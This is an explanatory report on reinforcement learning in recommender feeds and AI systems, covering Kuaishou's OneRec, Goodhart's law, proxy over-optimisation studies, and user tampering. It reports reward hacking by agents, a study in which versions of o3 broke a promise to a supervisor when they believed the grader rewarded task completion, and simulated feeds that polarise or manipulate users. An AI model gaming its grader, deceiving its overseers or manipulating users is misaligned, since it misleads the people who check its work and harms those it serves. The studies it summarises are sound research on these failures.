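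The paper presents this as learning from human preferences, but in the experiment a script supplied the preferences. The script compared stretches of user activity and preferred those with more scrolling per session and quicker returns, relative to each user's own averages. On logged data from a short-video platform, the trained policy scored 21% higher than the best competing method for session length and 55% higher for visit frequency. There was no live test. The method could use a person's own judgement of their month on the app, but here it learned a smoother version of engagement.

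### Feeds that generate their recommendations

The newest systems borrow their design from language models. Kuaishou's OneRec gives every video a three-part code, from coarse to fine, and generates the code of the next video to show much as a chatbot generates words. Its engineers first train it to predict which videos users went on to watch. The old recommender chose the videos those users were shown, so this training teaches OneRec to imitate it. The engineers then use RL to improve on the old recommender.

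The reward comes from a separate network that learns from clicks, likes, long views and other reactions to give each video a single personalised score. For a sample of users, OneRec generates 512 videos and the reward network scores them all. Training then makes a video more or less likely according to its *advantage*:

advantage = (score − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

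Kuaishou tested OneRec live on its two main apps, which have 400 million daily users. The *OneRec Technical Report* gives headline gains of 0.54% and 1.24% in the time people spend in the apps. These figures cover the whole system, including a last step in which the reward network picks the best of the generated videos. Without that step, the gains were 0.01% and 0.06%. In a separate comparison of OneRec with and without RL on the personalised score, RL added 0.26% in one app and 0.22% in the other. The company treats anything above 0.1% as statistically significant.

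The engineers also ran a test that used only the predicted chance of viewing as the reward. Training the model on its own latest output, instead of the original model's, raised that reward by 5.6% but time in the app by only 0.04%. They attributed the gap to a poorly defined reward and "slight reward hacking".

A second case was more like the boat in the lagoon. RL had caused more than half of the generated codes to match no video, so the engineers added a reward for valid codes and applied it to the model's five likeliest choices. Those five soon became valid, but the validity of the model's overall output rose and then fell. When the engineers applied the reward to five randomly picked choices instead, validity rose to 95%.

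Another fix dealt with content farms, which recycle clips from other videos. OneRec was showing more of their videos than the company wanted, so the engineers cut the reward for these videos once their share passed a set limit. Exposure to the videos fell by 9.6%, and time in the app held steady. This is a small, successful example of the patching that Christiano expects to become harder. It worked because someone had noticed the problem and could identify the videos.

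Later systems try to make the reward more reliable. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes training on users' actual reactions and adjusting watch time for video length, since a long video can otherwise earn a higher reward just for being long. *Adaptive Loss Balancing for Noise-Robust GRPO in Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports that one RL method improved some reward scores in offline tests but changed the time live users spent by an insignificant 0.01%. A variant that limited training to cases where the reward model seemed reliable raised time spent by 0.23%, though the two tests ran at different times and against different baselines.

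### How much of a feed is RL

Large commercial platforms now use RL to choose what people see, whereas in 2019 Ie and colleagues wrote that practical recommenders were largely myopic and that RL had mostly stayed in restricted domains. By mid-2025 OneRec was handling about a quarter of requests in Kuaishou's main feeds and all requests in its local services business. *UniVA* (2026) describes a generative system tuned by RL for advertisements on Tencent's WeChat. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) reports that generative retrieval now supplies 57% of what users see on Kwai Brazil, although further ranking stages still order its suggestions.

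These shares overstate RL's role, because such systems still rely mostly on supervised prediction. OneRec learned from about 100 billion examples of past viewing before RL began. During the RL stage, its engineers drew RL samples from only 1% of users and continued supervised training. The reward network is itself a supervised predictor of engagement. It does much the same job as the old weighted score, but it learns how to combine the reactions for each user.

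OneRec's published RL objective also scores each generated video separately and adds nothing for what the user does afterwards, so in the terms used earlier it is RL with γ = 0. The YouTube and Facebook systems of 2018 and 2019 counted rewards over hours or days. Any worry that a feed will learn to change its users' tastes to earn more reward later applies much more directly to those older systems, even though OneRec uses newer RL.

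Ranking by engagement, training by RL and planning ahead can occur separately, though critics of "the algorithm" often conflate them. For example, a feed can rank posts by engagement using a score with hand-set weights, without RL or planning. If such a feed makes people miserable, that is evidence against its objective, and replacing RL with supervised learning would not fix that objective.

The gains from RL in live tests are also small so far. The changes to REINFORCE raised viewing time by less than 1% each, and RL added about a quarter of 1% to time in Kuaishou's apps. Engineers measured these gains against systems they had already tuned heavily for engagement, and most of the tests lasted days or weeks. The results are therefore weak evidence of what RL could do with a better reward or a longer horizon. Even small percentages amount to a lot of time on a large platform. If 400 million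 people each spent an hour a day in the apps, an extra quarter of 1% would be nine seconds per person, or a million hours a day in total.

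## What happens to the real goal as optimisation gets stronger

An extra million hours of viewing a day helps viewers only if viewing time stays connected to what they want as a system increases it. According to Goodhart's law, that connection tends to weaken. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant described four ways this happens. In at least one, the real goal falls further behind the measure without getting worse, while others can leave people with less of what they want than before.

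*Regressional Goodhart* comes from noise in the measure. A feed that picks the videos with the longest viewing times will pick some that Bob loved and some that kept playing after he fell asleep, so its top picks will be worse on average than their scores suggest. Majka and El-Mhamdi's bell-curve example is of this kind, and the gap there was purely relative. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of rational agents, suggests that this kind is the easiest to correct, because anyone who knows how noisy a score is can discount the score accordingly.

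*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when optimisation goes beyond the range in which the measure worked. When Bob spends between 10 and 30 minutes on the feed, the longer evenings may well be better, because he stays when there is something good. This pattern gives no evidence about a four-hour evening. *Embedded Agency* describes this kind of Goodhart as harder to anticipate because the change can be sharp.

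In *causal Goodhart*, the measure is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it. Bob comments on posts he cares about, so his comments indicate satisfaction, but a feed that provokes him into commenting gets comments without satisfying him. In *adversarial Goodhart*, as *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises it, adversaries try to game the measure. A video maker who knows that the feed rewards viewing time might put eight minutes of chat before a two-minute repair. A capable enough optimiser could also do the gaming itself.

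### When the measure leaves things out

A measure can also do harm by leaving out things people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who values L attributes of the world and a machine whose reward depends on only J of them (J < L). More of any attribute is better, but a shared budget limits how much of them the world can contain, and each has a minimum level. The machine keeps changing the world only to raise its reward.

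Their example is a feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100, which represents limited attention and screen space. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the reward, because well-being is extremely hard to measure. The states in this table are invented, with a floor of zero for each attribute:

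| | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Reward | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The early trades are good. Because the budget counts the square of each quantity, cutting diversity from 6 to 5 frees 11 points, enough to raise revenue from 3 to about 4.5. Near the end, cutting diversity from 1 to 0 frees only one point, which raises revenue from 7 to less than 7.1. The machine still makes that trade because its objective gives diversity no weight.

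Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine reaches a stable state, every attribute left out of its reward will be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to increase something the reward includes, so the state would not be stable.

That outcome need not be bad, so a second theorem gives conditions under which harm is certain. It requires that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. This tends to hold when each further increase in an attribute adds less value or takes more resources than the last. If some omitted attribute also has a low enough minimum, optimisation eventually pushes true utility below any chosen level. The theorem covers every algorithm that drives the reward to its maximum, so better RL would not avoid the loss and might cause it sooner.

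The shared budget supplies the further premise that takes the argument from a relative gap to an absolute loss.

### Neth's objections

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth accepts the first theorem but thinks the condition in the second is both too weak and too strong.

The condition is too weak because the harm depends on how far a neglected good can fall before it reaches its floor. In Neth's example, happiness and beauty share a budget and the machine maximises happiness alone. If both start at 3, total utility falls from 6 to about 4.25. If both start at 2, it rises from 4 to about 4.25, because beauty reaches its floor before the loss outweighs the gain in happiness. The condition holds in both cases, so it cannot explain why total utility falls in only one of them.

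It is too strong because it rules out any utility function with a lower limit. Even if there is a limit to how bad Bob's evening can be, a feed can still spoil it.

Neth proposes two replacements. Under *Minimal Balance*, the best achievable states have at least one omitted feature above its floor. In that case, maximising the proxy cannot produce the best outcome, though it may still improve on the present. Under *Actual Balance*, some omitted feature is above its floor today, and every achievable state with that feature at its floor is worse than the current one. In that case, maximising the proxy eventually makes things worse than they are now.

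The feed in the table meets both conditions. Its best possible total is 20, with all four attributes at 5. If well-being fell to zero, the other three could add up to at most 17.3, less than the feed's starting total of 18. Neth also measures loss against both the best achievable state (the ideal loss, 5.9 here) and the starting state (the actual loss, 3.9). If the feed had started with 2, 2, 3 and 3, a total of 10, the same optimisation would have raised its total by 4.1.

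Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, since it is the claim that losing the omitted thing entirely would be worse than the present. Its advantage is that people can debate it case by case. It clearly holds for Bob's sleep, but much less clearly for the variety of celebrity gossip he sees. A real feed also has limited control over his sleep, and Neth grants that lack of control might prevent the failure. Both papers describe where optimisation ends up but not how long it takes, so neither shows how close any existing feed is to a loss.

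Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. The machine could leave the attributes the reward omits as they are, or people could keep changing the reward to cover whatever matters most at the moment, provided the machine works slowly enough for them to react. In their model, combining the two reaches the best possible state. Neth replies that this requires people to measure every attribute and how much it matters, and if they could do that they would hardly need a proxy. He prefers the more modest rule of stopping optimisation when things start getting worse. Even this requires people to notice when that happens, and the harm may be delayed or have another cause.

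### Measuring the turn

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the point at which optimising a language model against a proxy reward starts to make its answers worse. Human judgements are expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model judged 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these judgements to train smaller proxy reward models. They then trained a language model to score highly on a proxy and scored its answers with the gold model. The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

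To say how much optimisation had taken place, they used the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far the trained policy has moved from its starting point:

KL = average of log(π(answer)/π₀(answer)), over answers from the trained policy

Here π is the trained policy's probability of giving an answer and π₀ is the original policy's. If the two policies are identical, the divergence is zero. Drawing 1,000 answers from the original model and keeping the best gives about 5.9. Gao and colleagues used the square root of this number, d, as their measure of distance, and found that the gold score under RL fits

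R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The score starts at zero for the untrained policy. α describes how quickly optimisation helps at first, and β how strongly the benefit fades. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.4, with natural logarithms. The slope of the curve is α − β − β log d, which is zero when log d = 1.5, so the score peaks near d = 4.5.

| Distance d | KL divergence | Gold score R |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
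| 2 | 4 | 1.4 |
| 4.5 | 20 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.3 |
| 12.2 | 148 | 0 |
| 15 | 225 | −1.2 |

Up to d = 4.5, the true score is still rising, even if it falls short of the measured score. Between 4.5 and 12.2, more training makes the answers worse, though they are still better than the untrained model's. Beyond 12.2, they are worse than the untrained model's.

If the proxy were the gold score plus well-behaved noise, the gold score would never fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart and link it to β. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may keep rewarding length long after it stops helping.

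They found that under RL, as reward models grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, α stayed about the same and β fell steadily. Even a modest fall in β has a large effect. In the worked example, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from d = 4.5 to about 10.3 and raises its height from 1.8 to 3.1.

Policy size mattered much less. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from training. Their gold scores peaked at almost the same divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. In this experiment, a better reward model delayed the point where further optimisation became harmful, but using a larger policy did not make that point come sooner.

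Gao and colleagues also tried a common safeguard, a penalty on the KL divergence. It worked like stopping training early and did not improve the gold score at a given KL divergence, though they warned that this result might depend on their settings.

The general shape has held up better than the exact formula. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, but that a simple quadratic in d fits them about equally well. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data without finding a law for its effect. Their gold model was also only a stand-in for people, and their experiment could not detect the further gap that arises if human raters misjudge what is good for them.

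### Stronger agents in simulated worlds

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, reported a more worrying result about capability. They wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks, trained agents on them and scored the agents on the true reward. In their main test, they varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the task.

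| Task | Faulty rewards | True reward fell as agents grew | Fall was abrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| COVID policy | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Blood glucose control | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 5 | 4 |

True reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell abruptly at some size. Pan and colleagues call these changes *phase transitions* because the agent switches to a different kind of behaviour.

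In one traffic task, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The true goal was to keep average journey times short, but the reward was average speed. Small networks learned to merge with slight disruption to the other cars. Larger ones learned to stop their own cars on the slip road so that the cars on the motorway, which were far more numerous, never had to slow down. Average speed rose, but so did the average journey time, because some people never arrived. An engineer who had seen only the small networks' results would have had no warning of this.

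The other measures of capability mostly showed the same pattern. Giving the traffic agent finer control over acceleration left its proxy reward roughly constant but lowered its true reward. More COVID testing, which gave the agent better information, also slightly lowered true reward. In a version of Riverraid with too small a penalty for jerky movement, longer training raised true reward at first and then lowered it.

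The 56% figure comes from nine rewards that the researchers designed to be faulty, so it doesn't estimate how often real rewards fail. Some of the losses also depend on what counts as the true goal. In the glucose task, larger agents reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a loss because they assume a poorer patient's true goal is to keep costs low. A patient who could afford the insulin might consider it an improvement.

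The Riverraid agents show that a faulty reward can also be harmless. One reward encouraged agents to survive while shooting as little as possible, although the true goal was a high score. Larger agents flew better, survived longer and earned more points by passing checkpoints. But some agents found a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level, where it could survive without shooting anyone.

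To stop optimising when things get worse, people need a way to notice. Pan and colleagues tested detectors that compare a new agent's actions with those of a trusted agent. Each detector did well on some tasks but scored below 60% on at least one, where guessing would score 50%.

### Does capability make it worse?

Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy over-optimised no more than a smaller one, while Pan and colleagues found that larger policies often over-optimised more. Gao and colleagues compared policies that had moved equally far from their starting points, whereas Pan and colleagues compared agents at the end of training, however far they had moved. A larger agent could therefore do more harm in Pan and colleagues' study simply by moving further from its starting point, even if large and small agents did equal harm at equal distances.

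The tasks also differed. Stopping cars on a slip road is a specific trick that a small network may be unable to learn. Gao and colleagues' two policies were both large language models, and perhaps either could already write the kind of answer that fools the reward model. If so, capability matters most around the point where an agent first becomes able to exploit a flaw, but this is a guess. Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, and they acknowledged that this might hide a trend.

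Together, the studies support the claim that strongly optimising a fixed, imperfect proxy can cause an absolute loss on the real goal. They don't show that each improvement in RL makes such a loss more likely, and the results for larger reward models show that improving the measure can postpone it.

### Proxies that look good at first

Choosing a proxy that correlates well with the true goal does not always prevent these problems. Pan and colleagues found that agents exploited their rewards even where the correlation was clearly positive. The correlation was lower after training than near the start, but still high.

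In 2025 Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan proposed a definition of reward hacking based on this problem. They call a proxy reasonable if it correlates with the true reward in the situations produced by a reference policy, such as today's feed. *Reward hacking* happens when optimising such a proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the reference policy. The definition counts only absolute losses, not relative gaps.

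It also suggests a remedy. Let r be the correlation under the reference policy, and measure gains in standard deviations under that policy. Then

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how much the new policy changes the mix of situations and actions. If half of them become twice as common and the rest disappear, χ² is 1. The part of the proxy unrelated to the true goal could have contributed at most the square root of χ² to the proxy's gain.

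Suppose r = 0.6 and the proxy has improved by 2 standard deviations. If χ² is 4, the true reward has improved by at least 0.67 standard deviations. If χ² is 9, the formula allows a fall of up to 0.67. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore proposed penalising χ² during training, and found that this worked better than the usual KL penalty in several settings, including language models.

The penalty holds back good changes along with bad ones, which is a drawback when today's feed is poor. Estimating r also requires measuring the true goal at least occasionally. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows why the penalty might still be worth using, with a simple example in which training a language model on human preferences makes acceptable answers rarer, even though the reward had looked predictive.

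### When the system learns about its grader

Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy, a problem known as adversarial Goodhart, and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could. Language models have since become much better at finding loopholes. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 machine-learning conference paper, found that language models trained in four games with deliberate flaws often learned to exploit the flaws without being told to.

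A model can do this by learning a particular trick, or it can learn to work out what its *grader*, the process that scores its answers, will reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second *reward-seeking*. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model and a model that pursues what its developers intended will behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

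To test whether a model follows the grader's preferences or those of users or developers, the researchers changed what it believed those preferences were. They trained two copies of the model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. In one set, the grader rewarded a certain style of code and the users or developers preferred the opposite. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. The difference in how often the two copies used the style shows whose preferences the model follows.

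Researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from several stages of a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader. When the documents set users against developers, or either against a fictional EU law, the model's preference changed comparatively little during training. The model had become more responsive to the grader in particular rather than to authority in general.

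In another test, the model was asked to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then given a task it could complete only with that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The later version was the most honest of the four when it thought honesty would score well, and the least honest when it thought dishonesty would. More training made the outcome depend more on the grader. If the grader rewards the right thing, that may look like an improvement, but the good behaviour may not last when the model thinks nobody is grading it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers' shorter account of the work, adds that such a model could also do well on safety tests for the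 wrong reason.

These results come from one training run, the trend was stronger on some tests than on others, and the released o3 did have safety training. The results still show that optimisation can change what a system responds to. Neither Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model nor the formula for R(d) includes this possibility.

### Which habits spread

Researchers have begun to predict which behaviours RL will strengthen. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses an equation from population genetics, in which the spread of a behaviour depends on how common it is before RL and how much more reward it earns than the alternatives. In equations of this type, the logarithm of a behaviour's odds rises at a rate proportional to this reward advantage. If it rises by 0.1 with each update, a bad habit that appears in 1% of answers needs about 24 updates to reach 10% and another 44 to reach 90%. A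 habit with a constant advantage can therefore look negligible for some time before it becomes dominant.

The report's engineers fitted the one unknown constant on a single run and used it to predict the gains in reward across 318 runs. The predictions had a correlation of 0.79 with the results. The equation also predicted whether a reward would amplify or suppress a misbehaviour, using only measurements taken before RL began. If this works elsewhere, engineers could catch some faulty rewards before training on them, at least for misbehaviour they already know to look for.

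Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a more general framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It describes quantitatively which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis from a toy model. Working out what the grader rewards helps in every game, while a trick specific to one game helps only in that game. In the toy model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, as long as the training is varied enough.

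By this reasoning, a feed that only ranks videos gains little from a general habit of working out what its grader rewards, and its failures are more likely to resemble the stopped cars or the overlong answers. Assistants trained on thousands of different tasks are more likely to learn that habit.

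## How a system that plans ahead can gain by changing its users

A feed can also raise its score by changing its users, even without any insight into its grader. Its reward comes from people, who change partly because of what it shows them. If the system counts future rewards, it can gain by showing a user things that make him easier to engage later, even if he clicks on them less today.

Suppose a feed can offer Bob one of two items. Item A earns 0.6 clicks on average in every round and leaves him as he was. Item B earns only 0.4 clicks now, but it changes his tastes so that every later round earns 0.9. With discount factor γ, the returns are

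A: 0.6 + 0.6γ + 0.6γ² + … = 0.6/(1 − γ)

B: 0.4 + 0.9γ + 0.9γ² + … = 0.4 + 0.9γ/(1 − γ)

Multiplying both values by (1 − γ) shows that B is worth more when 0.4 + 0.5γ exceeds 0.6, or when γ exceeds 0.4. A myopic system picks A. At γ = 0.9, A is worth 6 clicks and B is worth 8.5, so a system that plans ahead picks B.

Neither sum includes Bob's welfare. Item B could be the first lesson of a plumbing course he comes to love or the start of a quarrel that will keep him up at night, and training treats the two alike if both lead to 0.9 clicks a round. It isn't always bad for a system to change its users. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an RL system that chooses the order of mathematics exercises. The system would be useless if it didn't affect what students believe.

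A system with an incentive to change people won't necessarily do so. The change has to be possible, it has to bring more reward than the system gives up to make it, and the system has to discover it from data. Researchers have mostly studied this in simulations, where they decide how the users respond.

### Polarising simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use the term *user tampering* for a recommender that influences its users' opinions as part of a policy for increasing long-term engagement. In their simulation, a recommender made 30 recommendations to each of five users, choosing each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source of political articles, and was rewarded for clicks. The "strong left" user began with a 0.4 chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 0.1 chance of clicking on each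 of the other two kinds.

The researchers added one rule, a much simplified version of a finding about real social media users. Under this rule, seeing articles from the opposing side made partisans more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a probability of 0.75.

Suppose eight right-wing articles are enough to take the strong left user to that maximum. Showing him only left-wing articles would get 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks, while showing him the eight right-wing articles first would get 8 × 0.1 + 22 × 0.75 = 17.3.

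The recommender learned this strategy using Q-learning, a standard value-learning method. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed left-wing users left-wing and centrist articles, which revealed their politics. It then showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, before switching to left-wing articles for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist, whom it had no way to polarise, got recommendations close to his original tastes. The same three phases appeared with new users who were not part of the training.

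Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a simple rule that recommended sources at random for ten rounds and then stuck with whichever had done best. It got about as many clicks as the polarising policy that training produced. They find this worrying because training repeatedly settled on that policy when others would have done about as well. The result also means that systematic polarisation got few more clicks than a rule that polarised people only by accident, even in a simulation built to reward it. They chose a simple form of Q-learning because it provably converges on the best policy, so the experiment shows which policy was best in their simulation. A deep RL system on a real platform might never find the equivalent policy.

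### Judging a feed by its users' earlier tastes

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to predict, before a company releases a new feed, how it would change users' preferences. They trained a model on records of what users had seen and chosen, so that it could infer users' changing preferences and simulate how those would develop under a different feed.

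The experiments tested the method on simulated users whose preferences were points on a circle. These users tended to drift towards preferences that the feed would satisfy. In some parts of the circle they also chose less randomly, which made them easier to serve. A feed trained with RL drove most users into one such region, and a myopic feed did so less strongly.

The researchers scored each feed's choices by the preferences users had at the time, the preferences they had started with, and the preferences they would have developed if the feed had shown them random items. They also trained feeds with a reward that included all three scores and so penalised unusual changes in preferences.

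| Preferences used for scoring | Myopic feed | RL feed | RL feed with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Original | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Under a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

RL produced 31% more engagement than the myopic feed, but judged by their original preferences, users got nothing from it. If those preferences are the right standard, planning ahead left users worse off than the myopic feed did. The penalty repaired this but cut engagement by 30%, a drop Carroll and colleagues call slight. A company that adopted the penalty would have ended up with less engagement than the myopic feed produced.

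A real company would also have to rely on its model of users, since it can't look up their true preferences. When the researchers trained and scored feeds with their learned model, the model estimated the unpenalised RL feed's total score at 7.17, although the true total was 3.36. It still correctly ranked the penalised feed far higher. The researchers acknowledge choosing a setting in which RL would act on its incentive to shift preferences. They also acknowledge that real people's preferences depend partly on beliefs about the world, which their simulated users lacked.

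### Why short-sighted training may not be enough

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that setting γ to 0 can fail as a safeguard, even though only a system that values the future prefers item B. Auto-induced distributional shift means that a system changes the mix of inputs it receives. A feed can do this by changing its users' interests or changing who uses it.

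In one test, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Defecting raises its reward by 0.5 in the current round and lowers it by 1 in the next. A myopic agent always defects, and the agent passes the test by defecting, because cooperating would mean it was giving up reward now to get more later.

A plain policy-gradient learner with γ = 0 passed. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners that had cooperated earlier were receiving the benefits when they were scored, so the procedure copied them. Large populations often ended up cooperating, although every learner was myopic. Q-learning with γ = 0 failed in three out of five runs even without this selection. It usually repeated its previous choice, so it tended to be cooperating when it received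 the rewards of having cooperated before.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site whose recommender tried to predict which articles readers would click. Each article in the top position increased readers' interest in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw visited more often. Population-based training made the predictions improve faster, but it also moved readers' interests further and changed the audience faster. The researchers stress that they built these shifts into the simulation and found that selection made them larger. The effect appeared only among recommenders that were right more than 60% of the time, which suggests that weaker ones couldn't exploit the shifts.

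Companies do something similar when they test several versions of a feed and keep the most successful. In a 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues suggest that repeated retraining and tuning could favour long-term manipulation in this way, even on platforms that don't use RL. Kuaishou's OneRec counts only the immediate reward for each video. But if its engineers compared versions by how much time people spent in the app after several weeks, they would favour a version that made people more dependent on the app, even if they didn't know why it did better.

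### The unbiased news feed

A system can still gain by changing its users when its reward is more respectable than clicks. *An Increasingly Manipulative Newsfeed*, a forum post co-written by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, describes a scenario in which a company accused of manipulating its readers promises to show only unbiased stories. Readers can label each story as biased or unbiased, and the company trains its feed to collect as many "unbiased" labels as possible over a month or so.

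The labels measure how unbiased a story looks to readers who are themselves biased. With billions of readers to experiment on, the feed might find a trick, such as placing one blatantly biased story among twenty others so that the twenty look fair by comparison. It could then adapt the trick to readers' politics, which affect what they see as blatant bias. Over a month, it could also gain from showing stories that shift readers' beliefs, if those readers then label more of its usual output as unbiased.

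The post responds to the idea that a system with bad aims would give itself away with clumsy lies before it learned to lie well. The system in this story does what it has done since its first day of training and gradually gets better at it, but never starts lying. One commenter replied that developers could test the feed on simulated people to see whether it manipulated them. That would help if the simulated people had the same weaknesses as real ones.

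The scenario is invented, and it depends on the feed learning from the effects of its choices. A program trained only to recognise bias in a fixed set of labelled articles would have no readers to influence.

### Products that look better than they are

*When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) presents an economic model of when this kind of knowledge about users helps or harms them. In the model, a platform offers a user one product at a time. Each product is either good, with a value of 1, or worthless. Some worthless products are "glossy", meaning the user notices nothing wrong until the gloss wears off. The user knows that glossy products exist but not which ones they are. AI lets the platform identify them from the experiences of similar customers, and the user doesn't realise the platform can do this.

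In the model, the platform charges a price equal to the user's estimate of the chance that the product is good. Suppose that half of all products are worthless, that half of the worthless ones are glossy, and that the gloss never fades. The user first pays 0.5 for a glossy product. As time passes without bad news, she rules out the worthless products that would have disappointed her by now. Half of all products are good and a quarter are glossy, so her estimate, and the price she pays for the worthless product, rises towards 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or about 0.67.

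The platform could have offered her a product without gloss. Two-thirds of those are good, but the rest will eventually produce bad news and end the sales. The glossy product doesn't carry that risk, so the platform prefers it. If the gloss wears off quickly, though, the platform earns more by steering her away from a worthless glossy product, because she will soon discover that it is worthless.

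Acemoglu and colleagues prove that AI makes users better off on average if gloss fades soon enough and worse off if it lasts long enough, while the platform gains in both cases. They also prove that if gloss lasts and users can't easily tell products apart in advance, a platform that already has many products can do more harm by adding another, because it is then more likely to have a glossy one to sell.

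Users end up worse off than they were on the same platform before AI. This harm depends on them not suspecting what the platform knows. If they took any unexpected offer as a sign of manipulation, the platform could not profit from its knowledge. Brookings' summary of the work, *A model of behavioral manipulation*, says warnings probably wouldn't change users' behaviour very much. The model doesn't establish how long gloss lasts on any real platform, so it can't be used to tell which of the two cases people are in.

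### Have feeds already made people more extreme?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks that feeds have already changed their users in this way. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he argues that an algorithm designed to maximise clicks can do better than simply showing people what they like: "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable." He writes that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, and he lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences of such algorithms.

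In the forum post *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, zdgroff (2021) accepted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would behave as Russell describes, but thought that people are hard to change. In zdgroff's view, any benefit to the system from changing them would be indistinguishable from noise, and small compared with the benefit of matching their existing tastes.

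Someone else in the discussion offered a simpler explanation. People click on extreme content, so the algorithm shows them more of it, which makes them more extreme. In that case item B earns more clicks than item A from the start, and a myopic system would choose it too. The users might end up just as extreme, and shortening the planning horizon would not help them.

Russell's argument also depends on predictable people clicking more. A man who never clicks on anything political is perfectly predictable, but the feed gets no clicks by showing him political posts.

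zdgroff proposed exposing one group of people to a recommender and then checking whether they had become more predictable than a second group. This could show that a feed changes people, but not that training favoured the change because it paid off later. Another participant suggested a better test, which is to offer the algorithm a choice between an item that people are likely to click and a less popular one that polarises those who do click. If it kept choosing the second, the simpler explanation would fail. Kasirzadeh and Evans define the exploitation of user tampering in a similar way, by asking whether the same training would have produced different recommendations in a world where recommendations had no effect on preferences.

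Outsiders can rarely run such tests. Carroll and colleagues note that Twitter published parts of its recommendation code but not the trained models, and that companies have little reason to help anyone prove they manipulate people.

Nobody in the forum discussion gave evidence that would distinguish the two explanations. The closest example was Facebook's use of RL to decide which notifications to send. That system does count later rewards, but one participant noted that Facebook's paper left it unclear whether a myopic algorithm would have worked as well. In 2022 Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

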